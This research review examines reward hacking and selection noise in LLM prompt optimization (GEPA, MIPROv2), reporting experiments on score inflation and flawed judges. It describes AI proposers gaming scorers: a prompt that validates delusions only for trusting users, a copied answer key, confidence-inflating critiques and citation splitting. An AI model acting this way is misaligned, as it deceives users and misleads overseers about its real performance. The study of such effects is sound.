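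Suppose 19 of 20 candidates are equally good and the remaining one has an advantage, either through an exploit or because it is a better prompt. The table shows how often that candidate gets the highest score, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. The columns for 24 and 256 tasks use the error sizes from the earlier calculations, and the first column corresponds to about eight tasks. These are direct calculations, not experimental results.

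| Advantage in points | Error of 10 points (about 8 tasks) | Error of 5.8 points (24 tasks) | Error of 1.8 points (256 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 45% |
| 10 | 23% | 46% | over 99% |
| 20 | 56% | 92% | over 99% |
| 40 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

In a small, noisy search, a 3-point exploit gains little, and so does a 3-point improvement, but a 40-point exploit wins almost regardless of the noise. If each candidate has a 5% chance of containing the exploit, a search over 20 candidates has a 64% chance of including it at least once. The search returns a 40-point exploit more than 60% of the time, close to that limit. With a 3-point exploit and 24 tasks, it returns the exploit only about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a candidate with no advantage.

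Adding tasks helps small exploits and small improvements equally. Going from 24 tasks to 256 raises the 3-point candidate's chance from 12% to 45%, whether its 3 points come from an exploit or an improvement.

Some exploits found in practice produce large gains. Wahi cites a prompt change that raised one judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, and an exploit that raised the score on a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases from a clean baseline of 68.1% to 100%. Gains of 57 and 32 points would dominate a search with the noise levels in the table. These examples can't be used to estimate how often proposers write such prompts, since people tend to report striking exploits.

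### Heavy and light tails

Extremal Goodhart is often associated with very strong optimization. One theoretical reason concerns the tail of the scorer's error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. Unlike the light tail of a normal distribution, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge errors are rare but not negligible.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how the expected true value V of selected candidates changes as the minimum score for selection rises. Each score is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. If X has a heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average of all candidates, because extremely high scores almost always come from large errors, which carry no information about V. If X has a tail as light as a normal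 distribution's and V has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing as the threshold rises.

Heavy tails can also make a limit on KL divergence ineffective. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour, by producing responses with extreme scores on rare occasions.

These theorems describe thresholds far beyond what 20 candidates can reach. They also don't apply directly to a prompt's accuracy, because accuracy lies between 0 and 100% and a bounded score cannot, strictly, have a heavy tail. The nearest equivalent in prompt search is a scorer that makes small errors on almost all candidates and a 40-point error on a small fraction p of them. The large errors then rarely affect the search until the number of candidates, K, approaches 1/p, which could be anywhere from ten to a million.

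Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer. The scores they examined looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random text. They also used an algorithm to search for high-scoring text. The best it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. A chat model would write that text with a probability of about e^−1340, so ordinary sampling would never find it, and the reward would be modest anyway. This suggests that small searches are safe, but the evidence is thin because both reward models are small by current standards, they scored responses rather than prompts, and the search did not cover every possible text.

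### Failure within 20 candidates

Light tails are no protection if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a scorer that is exact for the best and worst candidates but unreliable for the middling ones. The true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of V, yet nearly all extremely high scores belong to middling candidates. (The paper gives the limit of the expected true value as zero. A direct calculation gives 1, because candidates with V near 1 need the least luck, but either way the value doesn't keep growing.)

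In this example, by direct calculation, the winner's expected true value is about 0.6 with five candidates and about 0.45 with 20. With perfect scores, it would be 1.16 and 1.87. Choosing from 20 candidates is therefore worse than choosing from five, even though the example has no heavy tail and no proposer that tries to find flaws. A judge could behave like this if it reliably recognized excellent and terrible prompts but sometimes gave an ordinary one an extremely high rating.

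In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as best-of-n draws more samples. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how true quality changes with the score among the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring responses. If quality rises with the score among the lowest but falls among the highest, more samples help up to a point, which they call the hacking threshold, and then do harm.

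Under their theorem, expected quality has at most one turning point as n grows for any bounded measure of true quality, but this is not always true. If quality is high for prompts with middling scores, low for most with top scores and high again in the top 0.01%, expected quality can rise, fall and rise again. The four patterns are still a useful guide when the relation between score and quality is simpler, and a search over 20 prompts would seldom reach the top 0.01%.

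In one test, Khalaf and colleagues collected 60,000 responses from a language model to a single summarization request. They constructed a proxy score that matched the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, a softer rule that sometimes chose a lower scorer achieved a 10% higher true score than plain best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples. With 50 samples, the chance of drawing at least one response from the top 5% is 92%. Setting the softness correctly requires some measurements of true quality, so a team with only the proxy score can't use this rule reliably.

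The best-known measurements of such a rise and fall, now mostly of historical interest, come from Leo Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 optimized language models against reward models trained on the scores of a "gold standard" reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues report in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and that it fell less with larger reward models and more training data. They found a similar drop in 19.3% of their own experiments in small simulated environments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value explains Gao's results, because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. None of this work involved a proposer that reads a judge's explanations and writes a new prompt, so its curves can't predict how many prompts are safe.

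### Why distance does not rank methods by risk

Where a scorer is flawed can matter more than how much selection is applied. Wahi shows this with five possible outputs, which can also stand for five kinds of prompt. The proposer writes them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One scorer has a rare flaw and gives its highest scores to the two rarest kinds. Another has a common flaw and gives its highest score to the most common kind, which is worthless. These numbers give the following expected true values for the winner.

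| Candidates | Rare flaw | Common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.68 | below 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.59 | below 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.29 | below 0.01 |

With the rare flaw, a team that stopped at eight candidates would get the best result, and one that continued to 100 would do slightly worse than by picking one at random. With the common flaw, even choosing between two candidates does harm. Capping the number of candidates therefore protects only against the rare flaw. The common flaw should be easier to find beforehand, because anyone who checked the scorer on ordinary candidates would see the flaw in half of them.

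A method that stays closer to its starting point can be less safe than one that moves further. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the scorer wrongly gives a score of 1. The average overestimate at the start is therefore one third. One method can move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, where the second output is the wrongly scored one. This move has a divergence of 0.280 and lowers the overestimate to 0.15. Another method can only move to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, which has a divergence of 0.013, about a twentieth as large, but raises the overestimate to 0.4.

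If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its largest possible overestimate is at least as large, so the two can be ranked by their worst cases. But a search over the larger set of behaviours may never find the one with the largest overestimate, while a proposer that reads the judge's explanations may find it on the next attempt.

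## Experiments that re-score optimized prompts on unseen tasks

Several papers from 2026 re-scored winning prompts on tasks that the search never used, where a lead due to luck should shrink. The most thorough, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, used tasks with known answers, so a prompt had almost no way to raise its score other than producing more correct answers. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran GEPA on a more complex system whose outputs were scored by language models.

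### Small models rewriting their own instructions

In most of Hu and Tang's runs, a small Qwen model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters both solved the tasks and rewrote its own instructions. The tasks, drawn from three datasets, were to identify which of 50 types of answer a question calls for (TREC), sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories (Banking77), and solve grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each search started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read four of its failures and wrote four new instructions (K = 4). The best of these replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on a separate set of 600 held-out tasks.

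A program scored the outputs by fixed rules. For the two classification tasks, it compared the first line of the output with the list of labels and, if none matched, took the last label mentioned. For GSM8K, it extracted the final number.

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out tasks. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC 75 to 100% of first-round candidates beat the original. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and the task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Results were similar with stronger proposers, whose later rewrites helped 7 to 20% of the time.

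A small selection set is unreliable for finding good edits when there are so few of them. When the best of four candidates was chosen using 16 tasks, its lead over the average candidate on other tasks was between 1% and 51% of its lead on those 16. The Gaussian selection model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06 across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 tasks. Because the model's inputs came from the same runs, this result tests the model's form more than its ability to forecast.

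Hu and Tang also took the model's inputs from earlier pilot runs and applied the model to new searches. For edits accepted in the first round, the model predicted that gains would be overstated by an average of 9.0 points with 16 tasks, and the observed value was 9.1. The predicted and observed values were 3.8 and 3.2 with 64 tasks, and 1.3 and 0.1 with 256. The close match at 16 tasks is partly luck, because large errors in individual settings cancelled out. On Banking77, for instance, the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the observed value for the four accepted edits was 12.9.

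When the incumbent prompt had already won on the same tasks, accepted edits overstated their gains by less than the model would predict for fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the overstatement was 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. Lock-in would produce this gap, because an incumbent with a lucky score is harder to beat. The inflation still built up over a run, averaging 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after the tenth with 16 tasks.

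### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and a plan before starting 336 further runs. They used a new held-out set of 600 tasks and drew the proposer's failure examples from a separate pool, so the proposer never saw a selection task. The main comparison covered four combinations of model and task, each repeated eight times. The table gives averages, in points, for loops that kept any edit with a better score.

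| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 tasks | Inflation, 16 tasks | Held-out gain, 256 tasks | Inflation, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The clearest result is that inflation fell from 13–20 points with 16 selection tasks to 1–5 points with 256. The fall was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Twelve TREC questions appeared in both the held-out set and the remaining tasks, but dropping them barely changed the TREC results.

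The other hypotheses had less support. A larger selection set was expected to lead to better prompts, and it did for both models on TREC but not on GSM8K. Another hypothesis came from earlier exploratory runs, in which loops with 16 tasks ended 5.4 points below their starting instruction on Banking77. The new runs ended only 0.6 points below it, which is within the noise. Their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points, so a team that watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the search was improving the prompts.

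The last two hypotheses concerned stricter rules for accepting an edit. The Bayes rule, with a threshold calibrated on pilot runs, scored 2.1 points lower than the plain keep-if-better rule with 16 tasks, a difference just short of significance. A second rule chose the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It scored 1.6 points lower.

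The failure of the Bayes rule is puzzling because the rule works on single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed individual choices on fresh sets of 16 tasks, keep-if-better lost 0.47 points of true accuracy per decision on average. The Bayes rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted an edit in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Over a complete run, lock-in may already stop keep-if-better from accepting too many edits. One small trial is consistent with this explanation. Loops that drew fresh tasks every round accepted 33 edits over three runs, compared with 16 when the tasks stayed the same, and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The loops with fresh tasks also had fewer usable candidates per round, so the trial is not conclusive.

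### Whether stricter acceptance helps

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) takes a more favourable view of strict acceptance. PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. On each remaining task, it bets half of its current balance on the candidate, so a win multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The balance starts at 1, and PACE accepts the candidate once it reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the balance is checked.

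Shawn tested this rule on small Qwen models, using 40 tasks to select edits and 120 others to check each decision. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it brought a large and known improvement. Keep-if-better accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of these brought no improvement on the 120 check tasks. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers at random, which made the scores noisier. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on the maths task, of which 72 to 100% brought no improvement, while PACE accepted almost none.

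Hu and Tang likewise found that small loops accept many useless edits. The papers differ on how much harm this does. In Shawn's paper, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the two larger ones showed no clear loss. Hu and Tang saw similar damage in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones.

The benefit of a strict rule seems to depend on the size of the available improvements. Shawn's planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, which any sensible test can detect. When a milder handicap left 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 and keep-if-better gained all 18. On TREC, where the loop improved in several smaller steps, a conventional significance test on 16 tasks accepted only two edits in eight runs of the 1.5B model. Those runs finished 7.4 points behind keep-if-better, and the equivalent 7B runs finished 12.3 points behind.

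### Stronger proposers and better starting prompts

Hu and Tang tested whether these results came from weak proposers or from unrealistically crude starting prompts. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, the real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points. But the inflation with 16 selection tasks was as large as before, at 22.3 points on TREC, 13.7 on Banking77 and 21.0 on GSM8K. With 256 tasks, the inflation ranged from −0.8 to 4.3 points.

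A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77 when it rewrote its own one-sentence instruction. The size of the selection set didn't affect these gains, because nearly all of them came from the first rewrite. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction that the model had written in an earlier run, which is closer to the position of a company that already has a decent prompt. From that starting point, only 5% of rewrites on TREC helped.

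With 16 selection tasks, these loops had an average reported gain of 14.8 points on TREC, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the held-out gain was 0.2. With 256 selection tasks, the reported gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight repetitions. Hu and Tang decided to add the last four after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

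When there is little left to improve, nearly all of the gain reported by a small search can be noise. The reported gain doesn't shrink in proportion to the real gain, so a team can't use its size to tell that the search has run out of useful edits.

### GEPA and MIPROv2 on the same tasks

Hu and Tang also ran the two standard optimizers. Qwen3.5-4B solved the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the prompts. The table shows GEPA's results in points after 1,000 metric calls, averaged over five repetitions. The reported gain is the improvement over the starting prompt on the selection set.

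| Task | Selection tasks | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC with 16 tasks, half of the reported gain was real. Of the 19.6 points of overstatement, 14.1 came from selecting a final prompt that happened to score above its true level on those tasks. The other 5.5 must have come from a starting prompt that happened to score below its true level. On Banking77, almost none of the reported gain was real.

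A longer search made the reported gain less accurate without improving the prompt. After 2,250 metric calls with 16 selection tasks, GEPA had collected 91 prompts, and the reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. When GEPA started from one of its own best prompts, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

A larger selection set made GEPA's reported gains far more accurate, but it did not lead to better prompts. Scoring each candidate on the full set used more of the budget, which left less for search. At 1,000 calls, the runs with 256 selection tasks had yielded only three candidates, and the proposer had received feedback three to five times, compared with about 40 times in the runs with 16 tasks. The reduced search seems to have roughly cancelled out the benefit of more accurate selection.

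MIPROv2 shows the effect of selection more clearly, because it fixes its pool of instructions in advance and the pool was almost exactly the same 16 instructions at both set sizes. With 16 selection tasks on TREC, its reported gain was 11.2 points and its real gain on unseen tasks was 5.8. With 256 selection tasks, the figures were 12.1 and 11.4. Scoring the instructions on more tasks thus roughly doubled the real gain, but required 16 times as many metric calls. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, MIPROv2 reported a 5.0-point gain for prompts that were actually 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt.

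Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the selection model predicts. The excess is more likely to come from accumulated luck than from gaming, because GEPA writes new prompts by editing ones that have already done well on the selection tasks. If a judge had marked the answers, the same excess might have looked like a sign of gaming. An overstatement somewhat larger than the model predicts is therefore not good evidence of an exploit.

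Re-scoring prompts on a modest number of unseen tasks removes the bias on average. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 tasks that their loops had never used for selection, which took 128 extra metric calls. In loops with 16 selection tasks, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so telling apart prompts that differ by a few points takes several hundred tasks.

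### Smaller gaps and other kinds of search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found smaller errors under milder conditions. They tuned prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They then scored each search's shortlist of prompts on a separate pool of questions. The top score on that pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value.

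The difference of 1.0 to 3.1 points includes whatever real advantage the winner had, as well as luck, because the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. It is the expected result of picking from the shortlist at random, with slightly better odds for prompts that score higher. At the setting used, a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Zhang and colleagues also chose the winner on one half of the pool and scored it on the other half, repeating this over ten random splits. The results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the plain top score, and this gap is a better estimate of the luck involved.

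An error below one point is compatible with the much larger figures from GEPA. The search ended before anyone used the separate pool, so no prompt was derived from one that had scored well on those questions by luck. An error this small can still matter when choosing between a tuned prompt and the default one, because their scores are often about a point apart.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines searches that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the code, tools and instructions around the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, these searches did no better than simple test-time scaling, which spends a comparable budget on extra computation while solving the tasks. The evolved harnesses also generalized poorly to held-out tasks. The prompt studies lack a comparison with test-time scaling, which matters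 because even a real held-out gain may not justify the resources the search uses.

In the same paper, adapting the harness to one specific task beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench, two benchmarks that include interactive games, with matched budgets. If the true goal is to solve that one task, it doesn't matter that the harness fails elsewhere, so a held-out set is the right test only when people want the prompt or harness to work on new tasks.

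### What exact scoring rules out

Hu and Tang scored answers with a program rather than a judge, so a confident tone or an impressive explanation earned nothing. Listing several labels didn't help either, because the program counted only one. In the pre-registered runs and the GEPA runs, the proposer couldn't copy answers to the selection tasks because it never saw them. This leaves selection among noisy scores as the explanation for the inflation of 13 to 20 points. The result is strong evidence that searching over a few dozen candidates can produce a large false gain without any exploit.

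For the same reason, these experiments can't show how often a proposer would exploit a weaker scorer. If a scorer can't be exploited, a proposer will produce no exploits whether or not it would exploit a weaker one.

Exact scoring also rewards prompts for matching the habits of the people who labelled the dataset, and re-scoring can't detect this. One evolved TREC instruction includes a rule that questions asking "what nickname?" should get the label for creative works. Such a rule could raise even the held-out score by matching a quirk of the labels, without making the classification more sensible. A glossary of all 50 TREC labels, which Hu and Tang wrote by hand, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 37.2% to 54.5%, about as much as the search did. Much of the gain on TREC may therefore come from learning what the labels mean, which is useful if the goal is to reproduce them.

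### A research agent with judge models

The agent that Lumer and colleagues optimized answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. It has two prompts, one for a model that plans and writes, and one for a model that searches. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran the agent, and GPT-5.5 was the proposer. The score for each report, between 0 and 1, was

R = answer × (0.25·link + 0.30·relevance + 0.30·support + 0.15·numbering).

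The first factor is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it does not, so a wrong answer makes the whole score 0. The other terms measure whether the cited pages exist, are relevant to the claim and support it, and whether the citations are numbered correctly. Smaller OpenAI models judged relevance and support, and one of them also decided whether borderline answers were right.

Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA 24 training tasks, 24 selection tasks and a budget of 240 metric calls. It produced seven candidates, including the original pair of prompts. The best candidate raised the selection score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 held-out tasks, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The selection set overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

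Two repetitions with different random seeds gave a similar picture.

| Run | Gain on 24 selection tasks | Gain on 500 held-out tasks | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The held-out gain was clearly positive every time, but the overstatement varied almost fivefold. Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstatement to choosing the best of several candidates on few tasks with noisy judges. A rough calculation from their results supports this. The change in score between the old and new prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.32 per task, so the standard error of a gain measured on 24 tasks is about 0.065. If six new candidates were equally good and shared half of their error variance, the highest-scoring one would overstate its gain by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of about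 0.055. The three observed overstatements fit this, although their average of 0.11 is on the high side, as it was for GEPA with exact scoring.

Gaming of the judges can't explain the overstatement, because the same judges marked both sets.

### An answer key that earned nothing

Nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, was a list of training questions with their answers and source addresses, which the proposer had put under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". This list can't have caused the gain that failed to carry over, because the selection tasks covered different topics and the list did not contain their answers.

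Lumer and colleagues also ran the old and new prompts on the 24 training questions. The new prompt scored 0.090 higher, about the same as its gain on unrelated topics. The answers on the list covered half of the articles behind these questions, but questions about those articles gained no more (0.089) than questions about the other articles (0.090). The agent answered about 22 of the 24 questions correctly with either prompt, so the list had few errors to correct. Some of the list's entries also disagreed with the dataset's answers.

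The estimate that the list added nothing to the score is uncertain, because 24 questions with one run each give a standard error of roughly 0.065. Other comparisons support it only weakly. On 96 new questions about the same articles, the gain was 0.071 where the list contained answers and 0.154 where it did not, which suggests that the list did not help and may have hurt. Removing the list and two examples that contained answers lowered the score on 100 held-out tasks by 0.036, which is within the noise. A more direct test would compare the prompt with and without the list on the training questions.

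Lumer and colleagues call the list an unsuccessful attempt at reward hacking. It isn't an exploit in the sense used here, because an exploit has to raise the score. It is less clear whether it was an attempt at one, because GEPA's default instructions ask the proposer to write down facts about the domain. A proposer that follows them too literally could produce the same list without trying to game the score.

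The list matters for the exploit base rate whatever the proposer's reason for writing it. Copied answers appeared in the first accepted edit and remained in every later candidate, so limiting the search to six new candidates offered no protection against them. The list was harmless because each set covered different topics and the agent could already find the answers. If the training questions had also served as selection tasks, and the agent had often got them wrong, the list could have raised the score.

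Selection did not remove the list either. Across the candidates, the share of copied material correlated with the selection score at 0.83, because the same edits also contained useful rules. GEPA accepts or rejects each edit as a whole, so useless text can remain alongside text that helps.

### The effect of more detailed feedback

In the main runs, the proposer received feedback on how a report had done on each part of the score and why the judges had rejected its weakest citations. To test how much this mattered, Lumer and colleagues changed the scoring or the feedback and ran the search twice for each version. They then re-scored the results on 120 held-out tasks with the original scoring.

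| Version | Gain on selection tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with feedback on each part | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Scores reduced to three levels | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Judges score everything three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Proposer sees only one overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

When the proposer saw only the overall number, the search found nothing that worked on new tasks. The other three versions are too close to rank with two runs each. Reading explanations apparently helped the proposer find real improvements, such as checking that a cited page supports the exact claim.

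Detailed feedback could also help a proposer find a flaw in a judge, but this experiment can't show whether it did. Lumer and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a "gaming gap" and note that it was smallest for the original version, at 0.043, compared with 0.061 with only the overall number. But the same scoring produced both columns in those two versions, so a prompt that exploited the judges would have raised both. The gap in these versions mostly measures luck, and a difference of 0.018 between averages of two runs is too small to interpret.

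### What the same judges cannot reveal

The results on the 500 new tasks show that the agent's improvement carries over to new topics. But as in the message-sorting example, the same judges scored the held-out set, so the results can't reveal gaming of those judges, and the citations may be better only by the judges' own standard.

The scoring formula averages over the citations in a report and has no term for how many claims the report covers, so an agent could raise its score by leaving out claims that are hard to support. One of the winning prompt's rules, to attach each citation to a single claim, could also raise the score. Suppose a sentence makes two claims and its source supports only one. The support judge should give the citation a 0. If the agent splits the sentence in two and cites the same source for each half, one citation passes and the other fails, and the average rises to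 0.5. Readers may find the split version easier to check, but the source supports no more than before. Nobody has shown that the measured gain arose this way, though a gain of this kind would appear on every new topic.

Lumer and colleagues made two small checks of the judges. One author labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. On the 45 pairs with reported results, the support judge agreed with the author 80% of the time. In seven of the nine disagreements, it accepted a source that the author rejected. The relevance judge agreed with the author 78% of the time and was stricter than the author in all ten disagreements.

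These figures show that the judges were reasonably accurate on average, but an exploit depends on whether their errors favour one prompt over the other. The support judge passed five more citations than the author did, or 11% of the sample, which is about as large as the 0.095 gain in the support score on held-out tasks. If most of the citations that only the judge passed came from the new prompt's reports, these errors could account for much of that gain. The agreement rates pool both prompts, so they don't show whether this happened.

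In the other, more useful check, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, re-scored reports from both prompts on 12 held-out tasks. It scored the new prompt's reports 0.129 higher, while the original judges scored them 0.069 higher on the same tasks. If the new prompt had relied on a peculiarity of OpenAI's judges, its advantage should have shrunk under Claude, but it did not. However, 12 tasks are very few, and judges from different companies can share a weakness, such as accepting a source that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the fact. Human markers who didn't know which prompt had produced each report would provide a firmer test.

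## Experiments in which the score can be gamed

If researchers build a scorer with a known flaw, they can compute each prompt's true score alongside its proxy score and see directly whether the prompt games the scorer. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026, updated June 2026) uses this method. The paper mainly tests whether people can read an exploit in the winning prompt, but its experiments also show what GEPA's proposer writes when gaming raises the proxy score.

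### Three flawed scorers

In Hinted MMLU, a model answers questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The scorer rewards the model for following the hint on those questions and for answering correctly on the rest.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas, for instance that their tiles are tracking them. Each user has "memories" of past conversations, which show whether the user follows AI advice uncritically or checks it with professionals. The scorer rewards the model for confirming delusions only when the user is trusting. Biddulph and Carroll meant this to imitate training on user feedback, where a trusting person may approve of an answer that misleads them.

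In Word Chain, the model links words through familiar phrases (rock, roll, dice) and then critiques its own links. A judge model reads the critique while scoring the chain and may reject a link because the critique mentions a weakness. The model can therefore score higher with the same chain by writing that its links are sound.

Word Chain is a case of causal Goodhart. A critique that finds few faults normally suggests a chain with few faults, but an instruction to express confidence breaks that connection. The instruction works like the "always sound certain" prompt in the message-sorting example.

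Targeted Sycophancy is closest to extremal Goodhart if the reward represents user ratings that were checked against accuracy on people who can spot a wrong answer. Ratings agree with accuracy for those people, but not for users who believe whatever they read.

Hinted MMLU is harder to classify because its score conflicts with its goal even on ordinary answers. A correct answer to a hinted question gets no points. The closest match is the judge that accepted "delivery" for messages meant for the returns team, which also made a persistent error on familiar kinds of answer. But the error in Hinted MMLU is far larger and directly opposes the goal, whereas the regressional formula assumes that the error and the goal are independent. Checking the scorer on a few ordinary answers would reveal the problem.

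All three would count as adversarial under the broader definition, which requires no separate aim, but not under the strict one, because nothing suggests that the proposer was optimizing for anything beyond a better score.

These exploits can raise the proxy score by a large amount. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the MMLU questions correctly and the scorer gives one point or none per question. A prompt that makes the model ignore hints has a true score of 80% but a proxy score only a little over 40%. A prompt that makes it follow every hint raises the proxy score to 90% while lowering the true score to 40%. With an advantage this large, noise in the scores hardly matters, so the outcome depends on whether the proposer ever writes a prompt that uses the exploit.

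### What the proposer saw

In the basic setup, the proposer saw training examples, the model's responses and the reward for each response, but no explanation of the flaw, so it had to infer the flaw itself. This was easy in Hinted MMLU, where a wrong answer that matched the hint earned full marks and a correct answer earned none. Half of the questions were hinted, so even a sample of three examples would include at least one hinted question seven times out of eight. A flaw that affects one answer in 50 would show up in far fewer examples.

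In some searches, Biddulph and Carroll also gave the proposer responses from a teacher, a model they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same flawed reward. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so these responses could show the exploit in use. The proposer then only had to describe the exploit. The teacher's responses improved GEPA's results even when the proposer couldn't read the teacher's reasoning.

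The paper's most striking prompt instructs the model to sort users into sceptics and believers by reading their memories, then to debunk the idea for sceptics and validate it for believers. The prompt also gives the aim as reaching "Expert" performance, which suggests that this search used a teacher's answers. If so, the prompt shows how clearly a proposer can describe an exploit, but it is weak evidence that the proposer would have found the exploit unaided.

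Biddulph and Carroll's online summary doesn't include the number of candidates or metric calls. Their results support the claim that a proposer will write an exploit when the rewards favour it, but without those numbers they don't provide a rate per proposal for the K·p limit.

A proposer can also infer information missing from its feedback. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GEPA wrote prompts for agents working in teams. Neither the agents' observations nor GEPA's feedback included the label that marked something as unsafe. The optimized prompts still contained signals that could be used to predict the label, and the final test used separate episodes from the search. Predicting a hidden danger is a legitimate skill, so this was not an exploit, but a proposer could use the same ability to infer a scorer's tendencies from the scores alone.

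Even in a larger search, the proposer may find no useful rule, honest or not. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a GEPA run on Qwen3-8B, with the stronger GPT-5-mini as proposer. For each request, the score was 1 if the model's response and a human's response agreed on whether to endorse the user's action, and 0 otherwise. The score ignored everything else about the response, which left plenty of room for gaming. The search used 1,000 training requests, 1,000 selection requests and about 8,000 metric calls, but no revision beat the original prompt.

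With this budget, GEPA could test only about seven revisions if every one passed its minibatch and failed on the full selection set, but more than a thousand if they all failed on minibatches of three. One plausible reason for the failure is that the proposer needed a general rule for predicting what a particular person would say about each request. In Targeted Sycophancy, the user's memories showed which answer would score well. Prompt search is much less likely to exploit a flaw that no short instruction can describe than one that fits in a sentence.

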